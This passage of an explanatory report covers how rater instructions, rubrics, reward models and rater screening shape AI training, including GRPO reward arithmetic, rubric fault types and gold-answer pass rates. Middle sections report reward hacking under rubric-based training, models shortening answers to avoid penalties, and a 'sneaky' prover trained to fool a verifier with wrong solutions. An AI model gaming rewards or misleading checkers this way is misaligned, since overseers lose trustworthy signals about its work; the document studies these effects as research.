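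$$\frac{9!}{2!\,3!\,4!} = 1{,}260$$

The three counts need only a calculator. A rater who didn't see why the extra cube makes no difference might reach for paper.

When asked for just one solution, the models solved between 95% and 100% of the problems. When asked for several, they found between 110 and 184 distinct valid strategies, compared with 217 in solutions people had posted on the website Art of Problem Solving. This comparison is harsh, since the website pools many people's ideas and a single mathematician would probably fall short of it too. The models also found 50 valid strategies missing from the human set. On a smaller set of 20 problems, however, even the best model found only 39 of the 55 human strategies after three runs, so asking again didn't help much.

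A model's reasoning can become less varied even without step labels. *DyJR* (2026) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where no rater judges the steps. The trained model used fewer distinct strategies than the original. A training method designed to preserve variety reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Rewarding whatever works tends to concentrate a model on a few reliable methods, and a rater's preference for easy steps would add to that effect.

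Rewarding the process can even have the opposite effect. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), models had to propose research ideas. Adding a reward for the reasoning process raised the originality of one model's proposals by 5.29 points but lowered their predicted citation impact by 3.69 points and slightly narrowed the range of ideas. That model could choose among actions designed to express different degrees of creativity. With ReAct, a common format in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, the same reward sharply reduced both originality and predicted impact. So the effect depends on what the reward favors and what the model can do in response.

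Evidence from mathematics also suggests that a model can learn to play safe. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that when researchers used step scores directly in reinforcement learning, the models learned to analyze the given conditions thoroughly, which earned high scores, but then made a bad decision and got the wrong answer. Their responses also became short, which left less for the reward model to penalize. This is roughly what one would expect if a safe restatement earns as much as an insight, as it did under OpenAI's scoring.

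Step scores can also undervalue self-correction, even though noticing and fixing a mistake is good reasoning. OpenAI wanted to reward recovery from failed attempts, but its raters stopped at the first bad step, so they seldom labeled the recovery from a real mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) tests process reward models that treat everything after the first mistake as wrong, using solutions with correct final answers. The best model scored 0.98 on solutions with no mistakes but 0.88 on solutions that made a mistake and then fixed it. Other models had larger gaps, some of more than 50%.

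Whoever writes the instructions can protect unusual methods explicitly. OpenAI's protection was to keep reference solutions away from raters. Later researchers often have a model do the grading and give it a reference solution or a marking scheme, so they have to tell it what to do with a proof that takes another route. Three sets of grading instructions differ on this:

- The prompt in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tells the grader to treat the marking scheme as advice and not to deduct points merely because a proof uses different lemmas or a correct shortcut.
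- *QED-Nano* (2026) also gives credit for different valid methods, but a plausible step without enough justification gets only "conservative partial credit".
- *RefGrader* (2025) is stricter. An alternative to one of the main steps gets no credit if its justification is incomplete, even when the central idea is right.

A student with a brilliant idea but few details would score much higher under *QED-Nano* than under *RefGrader*. All three grading policies are defensible, but none of them follows from the mathematics.

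### The case for checkable steps

Still, there is a good case for preferring checkable steps. People will rely on models' reasoning when no one knows the answer, and they can only catch mistakes in reasoning they can follow. A rater who approves a step without being able to check it is guessing. Even if the 30-second rule sometimes rejects a true step, it may be worth using to keep reasoning *legible*, or clear enough for a reader to spot errors.

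Later work from OpenAI supports the worry behind this argument. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school math and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check.

The researchers then tried to train for legibility directly. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model wrote solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded most for correct solutions that the verifier rated likely to be correct, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier rated likely to be correct. The two models trained in alternation, so the verifier kept learning from the larger model's latest misleading solutions. As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful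 solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

The helpful model, which was trained to write legibly, was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Lightman and colleagues had found no such loss, but they only selected among finished solutions and didn't train a model to write differently.

This only partly supports OpenAI's 30-second rule. It shows that legibility can get worse without pressure to maintain it. But Kirchner and colleagues needed only problems with known answers, not step labels, so a developer may be able to make reasoning more legible without paying raters to decide which steps are clear. The sneaky solutions also show why ease of checking isn't enough, since a rater can read the line about the five colored balls in a few seconds and agree with it.

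Roytburg and colleagues studied legibility on a larger scale, using about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models. They showed weaker models progressively longer portions of each trace and recorded how often those models could then finish the problem. A trace that skips essential steps should help less. More accurate models tended to produce less useful traces, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that the best-performing models' traces rank lowest.

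Scores from open-source reward models didn't track this kind of usefulness, so a developer that wants legible reasoning can't assume an ordinary reward model will favor it. This supports including checkability in the grading instructions, but it doesn't settle how easy the reasoning must be to check. Reasoning that a contractor can check in 30 seconds meets a very different standard from reasoning that takes a specialist 30 minutes.

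Reward models can also distort the standard the instructions set. *CoLD* (2025) finds that process reward models tend to give longer steps higher scores regardless of the quality of the reasoning. If a developer multiplies the step scores together, adding a step slightly lowers the total score, while lengthening one slightly raises it. A model could then score well by packing more into fewer steps, which is almost the opposite of what OpenAI wanted from the 30-second rule.

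### Copied patterns and confident mistakes

The effects described so far come from rules someone chose to write. Instructions can also shape data in ways nobody intended, especially through their examples. Mercor lists examples among the common components of an instruction document.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers had written to test language models. On average, about 73% of the example questions in a dataset's instructions shared the same few wording patterns, and those patterns also appeared in about 61% of the questions workers wrote. In a dataset about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did nearly 88% of the workers' questions, though there are many other ways to ask about duration. When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples,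 the patterns became much less common, which is good evidence that the examples caused much of the repetition.

The repetition also affected what models learned. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the patterns, then tested them on questions that didn't. The smaller models scored about 25% lower on average on those than on questions that followed the patterns, and the larger ones about 8% lower.

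These workers were writing questions, while most PRM800K raters only labeled steps. The most similar work was in an early phase, about 5% of the data, when raters could write their own step if all the model's suggestions were bad. For labeling, examples probably influence how raters judge borderline steps. Someone who has read about 2^10000 may see stalling in any solution that lists more than about eight cases, even one that needs twenty. This is a guess, and testing it would require giving different examples to different groups of raters.

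Raters also have preferences that aren't in the instructions. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared the errors crowdworkers marked in model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides with the researchers' own careful checks of a sample. The models sometimes had hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the text sounded confident. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because raters in a related experiment passed the attention checks more than 97% of the time.

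Overall quality ratings had a similar problem, since factual errors lowered them much less than refusals to answer did. Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply sound more assertive. None of these tasks involved grading steps of an argument. The effect may well be smaller for the PRM800K raters, who had passed an entry test and were grading mathematics, where correctness is more clear-cut. A confident tone could matter more in law or medicine, where claims take more work to check.

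Reward models have the same preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark, by adding phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers. A good reward model should prefer a wrong answer that admits doubt to one that doesn't, but all five preferred the wrong answer without the doubt. Adding doubt to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by an average of 22.6%. The experiment doesn't show that human raters caused this preference, but one would expect it in reward models that learned from people like Hosking's crowdworkers.

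Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing a feature for hedging from the reward models' internal representations, but their results on length suggest some caution about such corrections. An older reward model favored long answers. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove that preference, and those models penalized length so much that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

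Grading instructions sometimes explicitly favor confidence. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* includes a prompt that has a model compare solutions with a standard answer. The prompt requires solutions to be free of doubt and speculation. The phrases to avoid include "let us assume", which mathematicians often use to begin a proof by contradiction.

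## How do expert-written rubrics and reasoning traces set the standard now?

Much expert work has moved from judging a model's answers to writing the rules for judging them. The PRM800K raters marked steps that a model had already written, whereas a rubric writer decides what a good answer must contain before the model writes anything. Another model then applies the rubric to every attempt.

In a feature for The Verge, Josh Dzieza describes how vendors organize this work. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people made up requests that someone might send a chatbot, wrote the ideal response to each, and listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Elsewhere in the industry, some people write only rubrics, some grade other people's rubrics, and some use rubrics to grade chatbots' answers. Some clients want rubrics only for questions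 that stump the model.

This work extends to fields that have no automatic test. A Mercor listing, *Rubrics Writer / Auditor is no longer accepting applications*, sought creative professionals to write briefs based on work they had delivered, and reference answers for grading a model's attempts. They would also judge qualities such as whether a model's prose "earns its length".

Once someone has written grading criteria, they are cheap to reuse. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts, with an average of about seven expert-curated criteria each. Using a model to grade all the answers cost about $12. The prompts tested whether a model followed instructions, which is simpler to grade than an argument, but the low cost shows how one expert's work can shape thousands of grades.

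### From criteria to reward

The grading model usually marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program turns the marks into a reward:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a finance expert writes a rubric for valuing a company. It gives 5 points for the right figure, 3 for using discounted cash flow, and 2 for stating the assumptions. Discounted cash flow adds up the money a company should generate in future years, counting later money for less. An answer that meets all three criteria scores 10 out of 10. Another answer reaches the same figure from the prices of similar companies and states its assumptions. It scores 7 out of 10, though it is just as good if the task didn't call for a particular method.

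What that difference does depends on the training method. In a common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an *advantage*, which measures how it compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Early in training, the model might attempt the valuation four times, stating its assumptions each time. Two attempts get the right figure, one by discounted cash flow (scoring 1.0) and one by comparison with similar companies (0.7). The other two get it wrong, again one by each method (0.5 and 0.2). The average score is 0.6, so the correct answer from similar companies has an advantage of about +0.34, and training still makes it more likely.

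Later in training, the model nearly always gets the right figure. Three attempts use discounted cash flow and one uses similar companies, so the average reward is 0.925. The attempt that uses similar companies now has an advantage of about −1.73. Training discourages a correct answer only because of its method, most strongly once the model is good at the task.

Reducing the weight on discounted cash flow from 3 points to 1 wouldn't help in that last group. The answer based on similar companies would score 0.875 instead of 0.7, but GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so its advantage would still be −1.73. Some variants of GRPO skip the division, and the smaller weight would help there.

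The example also understates how much the second method could lose, because different ways of valuing a company usually give different figures. If the expert used discounted cash flow to set the "right" range, a sound valuation based on similar companies could fall outside it. That valuation would then also lose the 5 points for the figure and score 0.2.

Another drawback of adding up points is that very different answers can earn the same reward, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. In the valuation rubric, the right figure with no explanation scores 0.5, and so does a wrong figure reached by discounted cash flow with the assumptions stated. Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a statistical model that estimates an answer's overall quality from the pattern of marks.

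Despite these problems, partial credit has an advantage for training. If every answer in a group of attempts at a question gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all eight attempts about 43% of the time ($0.9^8$), and an all-or-nothing reward is then useless. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), researchers at the investment company Vanguard, measured this in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, using a model that rewrites search queries. An all-or-nothing reward separated the answers in only 6.5% of groups. A graded automatic score did so in 41.4%, and adding an expert rubric raised that to about 44%. Most of the improvement therefore came from partial credit itself, which doesn't need an expert.

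### Criteria for results and criteria for methods

Rewarding only results protects other methods but brings back the weakness of outcome supervision. A rubric can avoid that weakness by penalizing spurious steps, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out.

In law, rewarding only results can be more restrictive than rewarding reasoning, because two lawyers can reach opposite conclusions and both have a defensible case. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) argues that a rubric that credits only the conclusion penalizes the lawyer who disagrees with the examiner and rewards guessing. It recommends crediting the reasoning, based on whether the answer states the legal requirement, applies it to the facts and weighs the arguments. So a criterion about reasoning is restrictive only if it requires one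 particular method. For example, "uses discounted cash flow" rules out other valid methods, while "chooses a suitable method and applies it correctly" allows them.

The broader wording is harder to grade automatically, however. A grading model can easily check whether an answer used discounted cash flow, but judging whether a method was suitable requires some knowledge of finance. People who write rubrics for automatic grading therefore have a reason to name the method even when they wouldn't insist on it themselves.

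A medical rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Scale AI, shows how a method can become a requirement. The rubric grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The reference answer uses a standard formula to get 780 units, then recommends only about 150, because correcting the problem too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 3 for showing the calculation and 5 for recommending about 150. An answer that left out the formula and its calculation but met every other requirement would earn 14 of the 22 positive points, or 0.64, even though the reference answer doesn't recommend the dose the formula gives.

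GPT-4o wrote that rubric from the reference answer, and the problem seems to come from working backward from one good answer. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system for writing rubrics automatically, tried having a model compare answers with an expert's and turn the flaws it found into new criteria. These criteria tended to treat the expert's particular choices as requirements, which risked penalizing valid alternatives. The experts on the Mercor project also wrote an ideal response first and the criteria afterward. An expert who used discounted cash flow in the response could easily list it as a criterion without meaning to rule out other methods.

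Rubric writers can plan for other routes. *RefGrader*'s rubric-writing instructions call for milestones that don't depend on the solution method, and *QED-Nano* tells its grader to match the steps of an unexpected proof to rubric steps that play the same logical role. Scoring gets harder when one route is shorter. In an example from the legal paper, one issue carries 4 points and another carries 6, but a lawful answer to the first makes the second unnecessary. Grading that answer out of 10 penalizes it, while grading it out of 4 gives full marks for less work. The paper's solution is to have an examiner set a comparable total for each route and to send unforeseen routes to a person. In reinforcement learning, though, a model may produce thousands of answers an hour, too many for an expert to review every unusual one.

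*QEDBENCH* (2026) has two kinds of rubric for university-level proofs, one based on what a particular course expects and one on what an expert would accept as correct. A proof could do well on one and badly on the other, for example if it is correct but uses a method the exercise was meant to exclude. A developer that buys rubrics needs to know which standard they apply.

### Training on rubrics

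Rubric rewards do improve models, at least on tests that resemble the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations that comes with criteria written by physicians. They compared several sources of reward:

| How the model trained | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
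| One overall rating per answer | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the ones a model wrote from reference answers, so experts may not need to write the criteria. Without a reference answer, the model's rubrics were clearly worse. Experts seem to contribute mostly by showing what a good answer looks like, so *Rubricon*'s warning about criteria drawn from one answer matters more.

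HealthBench grades answers by rubric, which favors models trained on rubrics. But in a separate experiment, models trained on rubrics also scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a single overall rating on a multiple-choice science test graded without a rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues got the best results in their main experiments when they gave the grading model the whole rubric and used its single overall rating as the reward, instead of the weighted sum. A model grading this way could overlook a missing discounted cash flow in an otherwise excellent valuation, or penalize the omission more heavily than the expert intended, and nobody would see how it reached the rating.

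Later work from Scale AI is less encouraging. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and tested how much of the improvement was real. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the grading model had just started to credit. With a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

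In about one in six of those mistakes, the grader gave credit to an answer that contained the main claim but lacked a supporting element the rubric required, such as the rationale. Training on these grades can therefore reward a model for the conclusion alone, even when the rubric requires reasons.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who assessed the answers without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Under such a rubric, an answer can earn points for ten relevant facts and lose none for an eleventh that is false. This explanation fits the results well, though the evidence for it is correlational.

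Hiding part of a rubric can make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely too heavily on any one of them. In the valuation example, the answer based on similar companies would score 1.0 when the discounted cash flow criterion was left out but lower when it was included, so the bias would remain. According to the paper's analysis, before GRPO divides by the spread of scores, dropout only rescales the average push toward each answer.

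### Faults in the rubrics themselves

Good grading can't rescue a rubric that measures the wrong thing. The most detailed study of such faults comes from Snorkel AI, which is itself a vendor and has a commercial interest in showing that rubrics need quality control. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, had experts write critiques of real rubrics, used a model to propose categories, and had the experts revise them until new rubrics stopped revealing new faults. They ended up with nine types, shown here with invented examples from a valuation task:

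| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The analysis is insightful," with no hint of what that means |
| Ungrounded verification | "The market data is accurate," with no source to check against |
| Non-atomic | A single all-or-nothing item covers the figure, the assumptions and the risks |
| Missing criteria | The task asks about debt, but no item covers it |
| Rigid | Only discounted cash flow earns credit, though the task allows other methods |
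| Redundant criteria | "States assumptions" and "makes assumptions explicit" both earn points |
| Hackable | Ten listed risks earn full marks, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | Points go to a recommendation to buy, which the task didn't request |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Clear headings earn more than the right figure |

Aich and colleagues' headline finding is that expert-written rubrics sometimes tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. They studied 60 rubrics written by human experts for two tests of AI agents, GDPval and Terminal-Bench. Panelists labeled each criterion essential or not, and the researchers checked whether the criteria that more panelists called essential also carried more weight. The relationship was reversed in 10 of the 48 rubrics for which they could calculate it.

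The "expert panel" mentioned in the abstract consisted of five expert personas that GPT-5.5 generated for each task. So the result shows a disagreement between human experts and a model simulating experts, and the humans may sometimes have been right. A real paramedic might heavily weight a detail that a simulated one considers minor. On average, the weights had a weak positive correlation with the panel's votes (about 0.2).

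Another figure from the study seems at least as important. For each rubric, the researchers calculated the largest share of the score an answer could keep if it failed one essential criterion and met all the others. The average was 95%, because when a rubric has many criteria, each one counts for little. An argument with one fatal gap fails, but a weighted sum can still score it highly unless the rubric's author sets a large penalty for that gap.

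Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged good rubrics to test whether faults are detectable. They applied each of eight faults to all 60 rubrics, affecting half the criteria each time, which produced 480 damaged versions. Lighter and heavier damage to 15 of the rubrics brought the total to 720. They tested a ninth fault, bad weights, separately. They calculated 17 measures of quality, such as how many panelists considered a criterion essential, and trained a simple classifier to identify the fault from changes in these measures.

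On the 480 half-damaged versions, the classifier named the right fault 75.0% of the time. A leading model that read the rubrics and named the fault directly was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognized undamaged rubrics as sound only 18% of the time. But the comparison favored the classifier, because it had each rubric's scores from before the damage. A vendor checking a new rubric has no undamaged version to compare it with. The classifier is also not much help in finding rigid criteria, which exclude valid methods, because it often confused them with misaligned ones. When the researchers changed only the weights, 16 of the 17 measures stayed the same.

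Both sets of rubrics came from tests, not training data, so the study doesn't show what a model learns from a faulty rubric. Aich and colleagues suggest training models on clean and damaged rubrics and comparing the results. That would be the most direct test of whether a rubric that requires discounted cash flow makes a model lose the ability to use other methods.

There is better evidence that a bad rubric misleads the model that uses it to judge. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) asked a model to pick the better answer from pairs in which the worse one had the more attractive style. Without a rubric, or with a random one, it was right about 61% or 62% of the time. Good rubrics raised that to 74.7%, while bad ones reduced it to 49.3%, about chance. A second model showed the same pattern, with 58.5% for good rubrics and 39.6% for bad ones.

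Models wrote those rubrics, and GPT-5 sorted them into good and bad partly by how well they distinguished the better answer from the worse one, so some of the difference is built into the definition. But the bad rubrics also lowered the judging model's score below its score without a rubric, which means that it followed bad criteria even on questions it could have answered correctly by itself.

### Testing a rubric before training on it

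Testing a rubric before training may catch a bad one before it does harm. Bansal and colleagues included such a test in their method at Vanguard. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained what made some better than others. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether a query kept the meaning of the original question. Before any training, they compared the rubric's scores with expert judgments they had held back and found that the rubric ranked strong rewrites above weak ones.

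After training with the rubric, the search system placed a document with the answer in its top three results for 74.0% of questions, compared with 71.9% for the original queries and 68.0% after training on an all-or-nothing reward. Changing the weight on the rubric made little difference. Two judges not involved in training or shown the rubric also rated the resulting answers slightly higher. But the experiment didn't include a rubric that had skipped the check, so it doesn't show whether the check contributed to the improvement.

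Kawabata and Sugawara trained the judging model itself to decide whether a rubric was helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones. This improved its accuracy on a standard test by up to 6.5 points over a similar model that judged without rubrics. This approach would also let a model overrule an expert's criteria, which a developer might not want in medicine or law.

Both approaches can catch a rubric that departs from a trusted set of judgments, but not a preference that those judgments share. If every expert in the sample values companies by discounted cash flow, a rubric that requires that method will agree with them and pass. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a small group's blind spots can spread through the trained model and that agreement with the group's experts isn't evidence of fairness or safety. To find a rigid criterion, someone has to use the rubric to score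 good answers that rely on other methods and check whether they lose points. The test is easy to run once a vendor has thought of those methods.

### Reasoning traces in a chatbot's voice

A rubric usually grades only the answer a user sees, so on many projects the model's reasoning just has to lead to a good answer. In *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), which uses rubrics to train AI agents to behave safely, the reward deducts 0.6 if the model's final response comes with no reasoning, but doesn't otherwise grade what the reasoning says. Some rubrics do grade reasoning. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) describes a model that wrote criteria for its own reasoning and improved when rewarded for meeting them, even with no reward for right answers. Random rewards didn't have that effect.

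Human-written reasoning traces influence that hidden part more directly. According to Dzieza, vendors ask some workers to explain every step they took to reach an ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. In the valuation task, an expert might write that the company has steady income, so a discounted cash flow makes sense, then choose a growth rate, notice that it looks too high, and lower it.

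A developer would normally use such a trace for imitation. It adjusts the model to make the trace as probable as possible, one word or piece of a word at a time:

$$\text{maximize} \quad \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the task and $y_t$ is the next piece of the trace. The objective doesn't give extra weight to the steps that matter, so the model learns the expert's turns of phrase along with the choice of method, the order of the steps and the habit of double-checking.

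A trace is in one sense more restrictive than a rubric, because it demonstrates a single method, while a model can satisfy a rubric in any words and, if the criteria allow it, by any method. Training on a trace that begins with "project the cash flows" makes the model more likely to begin that way and less likely to begin in other ways, including sound ones. A large collection of traces could avoid this if the experts worked differently from one another and the vendor didn't edit out the differences.

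The evidence suggests that imitation alone is a weak way to teach good reasoning. It came last in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, though the model there imitated finished answers rather than traces. Loye and colleagues compared rubric rewards with imitation of complete examples, including the actions an agent took. For one model, imitation reduced the average rate of unsafe behavior from 52.7% to 39.1%, while rubric rewards reduced it to 15.9%. Imitation also hurt the model's ability to use tools much more than rubric rewards did. A different model wrote the examples, so the result may not hold for examples carefully written by people. Developers can also train a model on traces first and then use rewards to improve it.

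It's much less clear whether the traces reflect how experts reason. Nobody seems to have published a comparison, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. The expert writes the trace to explain an answer that already exists, so it is easy to leave out false starts. Experienced people also often recognize a good solution before they can say why. The designers in Mercor's listing, for example, have to judge whether choices of type and color are deliberate. Many could do that at a glance and would have to invent the intermediate steps if a client wanted them. Writing in a chatbot's voice makes the trace more artificial, and a deadline encourages shortcuts.

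An expert's reasoning trace can be useful without being a faithful record of how the expert solved the problem. Students learn a lot from tidy mathematical proofs that leave out months of confusion. A tidy trace can also be easier to check. But it can't teach a model what to do when its first few ideas fail, because the expert has removed the failed attempts. To test how much this matters, researchers could record experts thinking aloud as they work, have them write traces for the same tasks afterward, and train one model on each version. If the model trained on tidy traces reasoned just as well on new problems, the difference would hardly matter for performance. It would still matter to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out how it reached its answer, because the model would have learned from explanations that experts wrote after solving the problem.

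## How do entry tests, gold answers and reviews make raters conform?

Vendors and developers make raters conform mainly by comparing each rater's judgments with someone else's and removing raters who disagree too often. The comparisons start before a rater does any paid work and continue for as long as the rater stays. Most of the disagreement they reveal probably comes from bad work, but some comes from raters who understand a rule and think it is wrong.

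### Getting onto a project

At Mercor, a language model makes the first assessment of an applicant's reasoning in a 20-minute video interview, where it asks about the résumé and follows up on the answers. According to Contrary Research, it assesses reasoning ability, clarity and knowledge of the field. For some roles, applicants analyze a model's answer with a rubric in a written exercise before the interview. They can retake the interview up to three times, and a pass counts for similar roles, so a physician who passes an assessment of diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to repeat it for the next project.

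Mercor saves everyone time by using one assessment to decide whether a person gets onto many projects. However, if the interviewer underrates people who reason well but explain themselves badly, all of those projects will lack them. Mercor could compare interview scores with the quality of people's later work, but it would have no later work to compare for the people it turned away.

New recruits then prove their identity, pass a background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. None of this concerns how they reason, but the agreement can make it hard for a rater who later loses work over a disputed judgment to show that judgment to an outsider. Dzieza quotes one from Mercor that lets workers describe their projects only in broad terms.

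### Thirty test questions

Many projects also test applicants on the task itself. The best-documented test comes from OpenAI's project on mathematical solutions. Lightman and colleagues had every rater label 30 solutions that they had already labeled, and admitted to the main phase only raters who agreed with these gold answers at least 75% of the time.

An ordinary task in OpenAI's *PRM800K* shows what such a test can detect. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model's solution restates the question, suggests breaking both numbers into prime factors, and then wrongly gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. The rater marked the wrong line negative and the two lines before it neutral.

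Any competent rater should catch the false claim. The suggestion to use prime factors is more debatable, because it is the key to the problem and another rater could easily have rated it positive. But the test, as Lightman and colleagues describe it, measured whether raters rejected the bad steps, so disagreeing about the suggestion probably wouldn't have counted against anyone. The researchers could also mark several steps in a solution as reasonable to reject, which gave raters a little more room to disagree.

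To reach 75%, a rater had to match the gold answers on at least 23 of the 30 questions. Suppose a rater departs from the gold answer on each question with probability $d$, independently of the other questions. The chance of passing is the chance of seven departures or fewer:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{30}{k}\, d^{\,k} (1-d)^{30-k}$$

| Share of questions on which the rater departs from the gold answers | Chance of passing |
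|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 25% | 51% |
| 30% | 28% |

Even this fairly forgiving test changes who does the work. If half of 100 applicants depart from the gold answers 10% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, about 50 from the first group and 14 from the second will pass. The people who disagree more often shrink from half of the applicants to 22% of the raters.

A higher pass mark would be far more selective. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by a union of Google workers and an advocacy group, describes a GlobalLogic worker in Texas who was expected to reach 97% accuracy while working from Google Docs that didn't cover the range of AI responses raters saw. On a test of 30 questions, a 97% pass mark would allow no departures from the expected answers. A rater who departs 10% of the time would pass about 4% of the time, and even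 one who departs 2% of the time would fail nearly half the time. That standard may be reasonable for checking arithmetic, but it makes little sense for judging arguments, because good raters will disagree about them more often than it allows.

The score also doesn't show why a rater disagreed. Two applicants might both depart from the gold answers on 30% of the questions, one because he skims the solutions and misses errors, the other because he checks every line but won't follow OpenAI's instruction to reject a true step if checking it takes pencil and paper. Both will probably fail, but the first applicant's departures should be scattered, while nearly all of the second's should involve the same kind of step. OpenAI released its raters' answers to the test questions with an anonymous code for each rater, so researchers can look for such patterns.

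### Hidden questions

OpenAI's researchers kept testing raters after they passed the entry test. In each of the ten rounds of the project's main phase, they mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into the ordinary work. They removed raters who did badly and used the results to prepare teaching material on common mistakes. This material would help a rater who had misread the instructions, but one who had understood them and disagreed had to comply or risk removal.

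A rater who stayed for all ten rounds would have answered between 100 and 200 hidden problems. Lightman and colleagues don't give the score below which they removed raters, but suppose it was 75% on 150 hidden problems, the same pass mark as on the entry test. A rater who departs from the gold answers 30% of the time would pass only about 9% of the time, compared with 28% on the entry test. One who departs 10% of the time would almost always pass. The hidden problems would therefore separate these two kinds of rater much more reliably than the entry test does.

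Hidden tests also affect work that nobody checks. A rater who can't tell which problems are tests has to treat all of them as tests, and the safest approach is to guess how the researchers would label each step. This clearly improves a careless rater's work, but it can lead a careful rater to suppress good objections on thousands of steps that have no gold answer.

### Measuring care instead of agreement

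Vendors could check whether raters are careful without checking whether they agree with an expert. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches mathematically. It studies preference labels, where a rater picks the better of two answers, so its results apply only loosely to judging steps in a proof.

In their model, a rater considers a share $\eta$ of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that the rater agrees with an expert is

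$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \text{average of } 4\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac12\right)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does.

If one answer is clearly better, both chances might be 0.9. A rater who is always careful would then agree with the expert 82% of the time, and a rater who is careful on only 80% of items would agree about 76% of the time. An expert could detect that difference with a reasonable number of checks. If the choice is close and both chances are 0.6, the figures are 52.0% and 51.6%, which are almost impossible to tell apart.

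Liu and colleagues applied a related calculation to four real preference datasets. On three of them, where most choices were close, even an ideal test would require checking 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. On the fourth, where one answer was usually clearly better, it would require far fewer. They point out that a company checking several hundred of a rater's 1,000 weekly labels might as well have the experts do the labeling, although someone would then have to check the experts.

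Under the same formula, careful raters who usually disagree with the expert can score lower than raters who guess. If careful raters prefer the first answer only 10% of the time and the expert prefers it 90% of the time, $\bar{c}$ is negative. A careful rater would then agree with the expert 18% of the time, compared with 50% for someone flipping a coin. Liu and colleagues think a rater and an expert are unlikely to disagree on most of a dataset, which seems right. But the two could easily disagree about one kind of step, such as true steps that take a long time to check.

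The alternative is a *self-consistency check*, which gives a rater some items twice and measures how often the two answers match:

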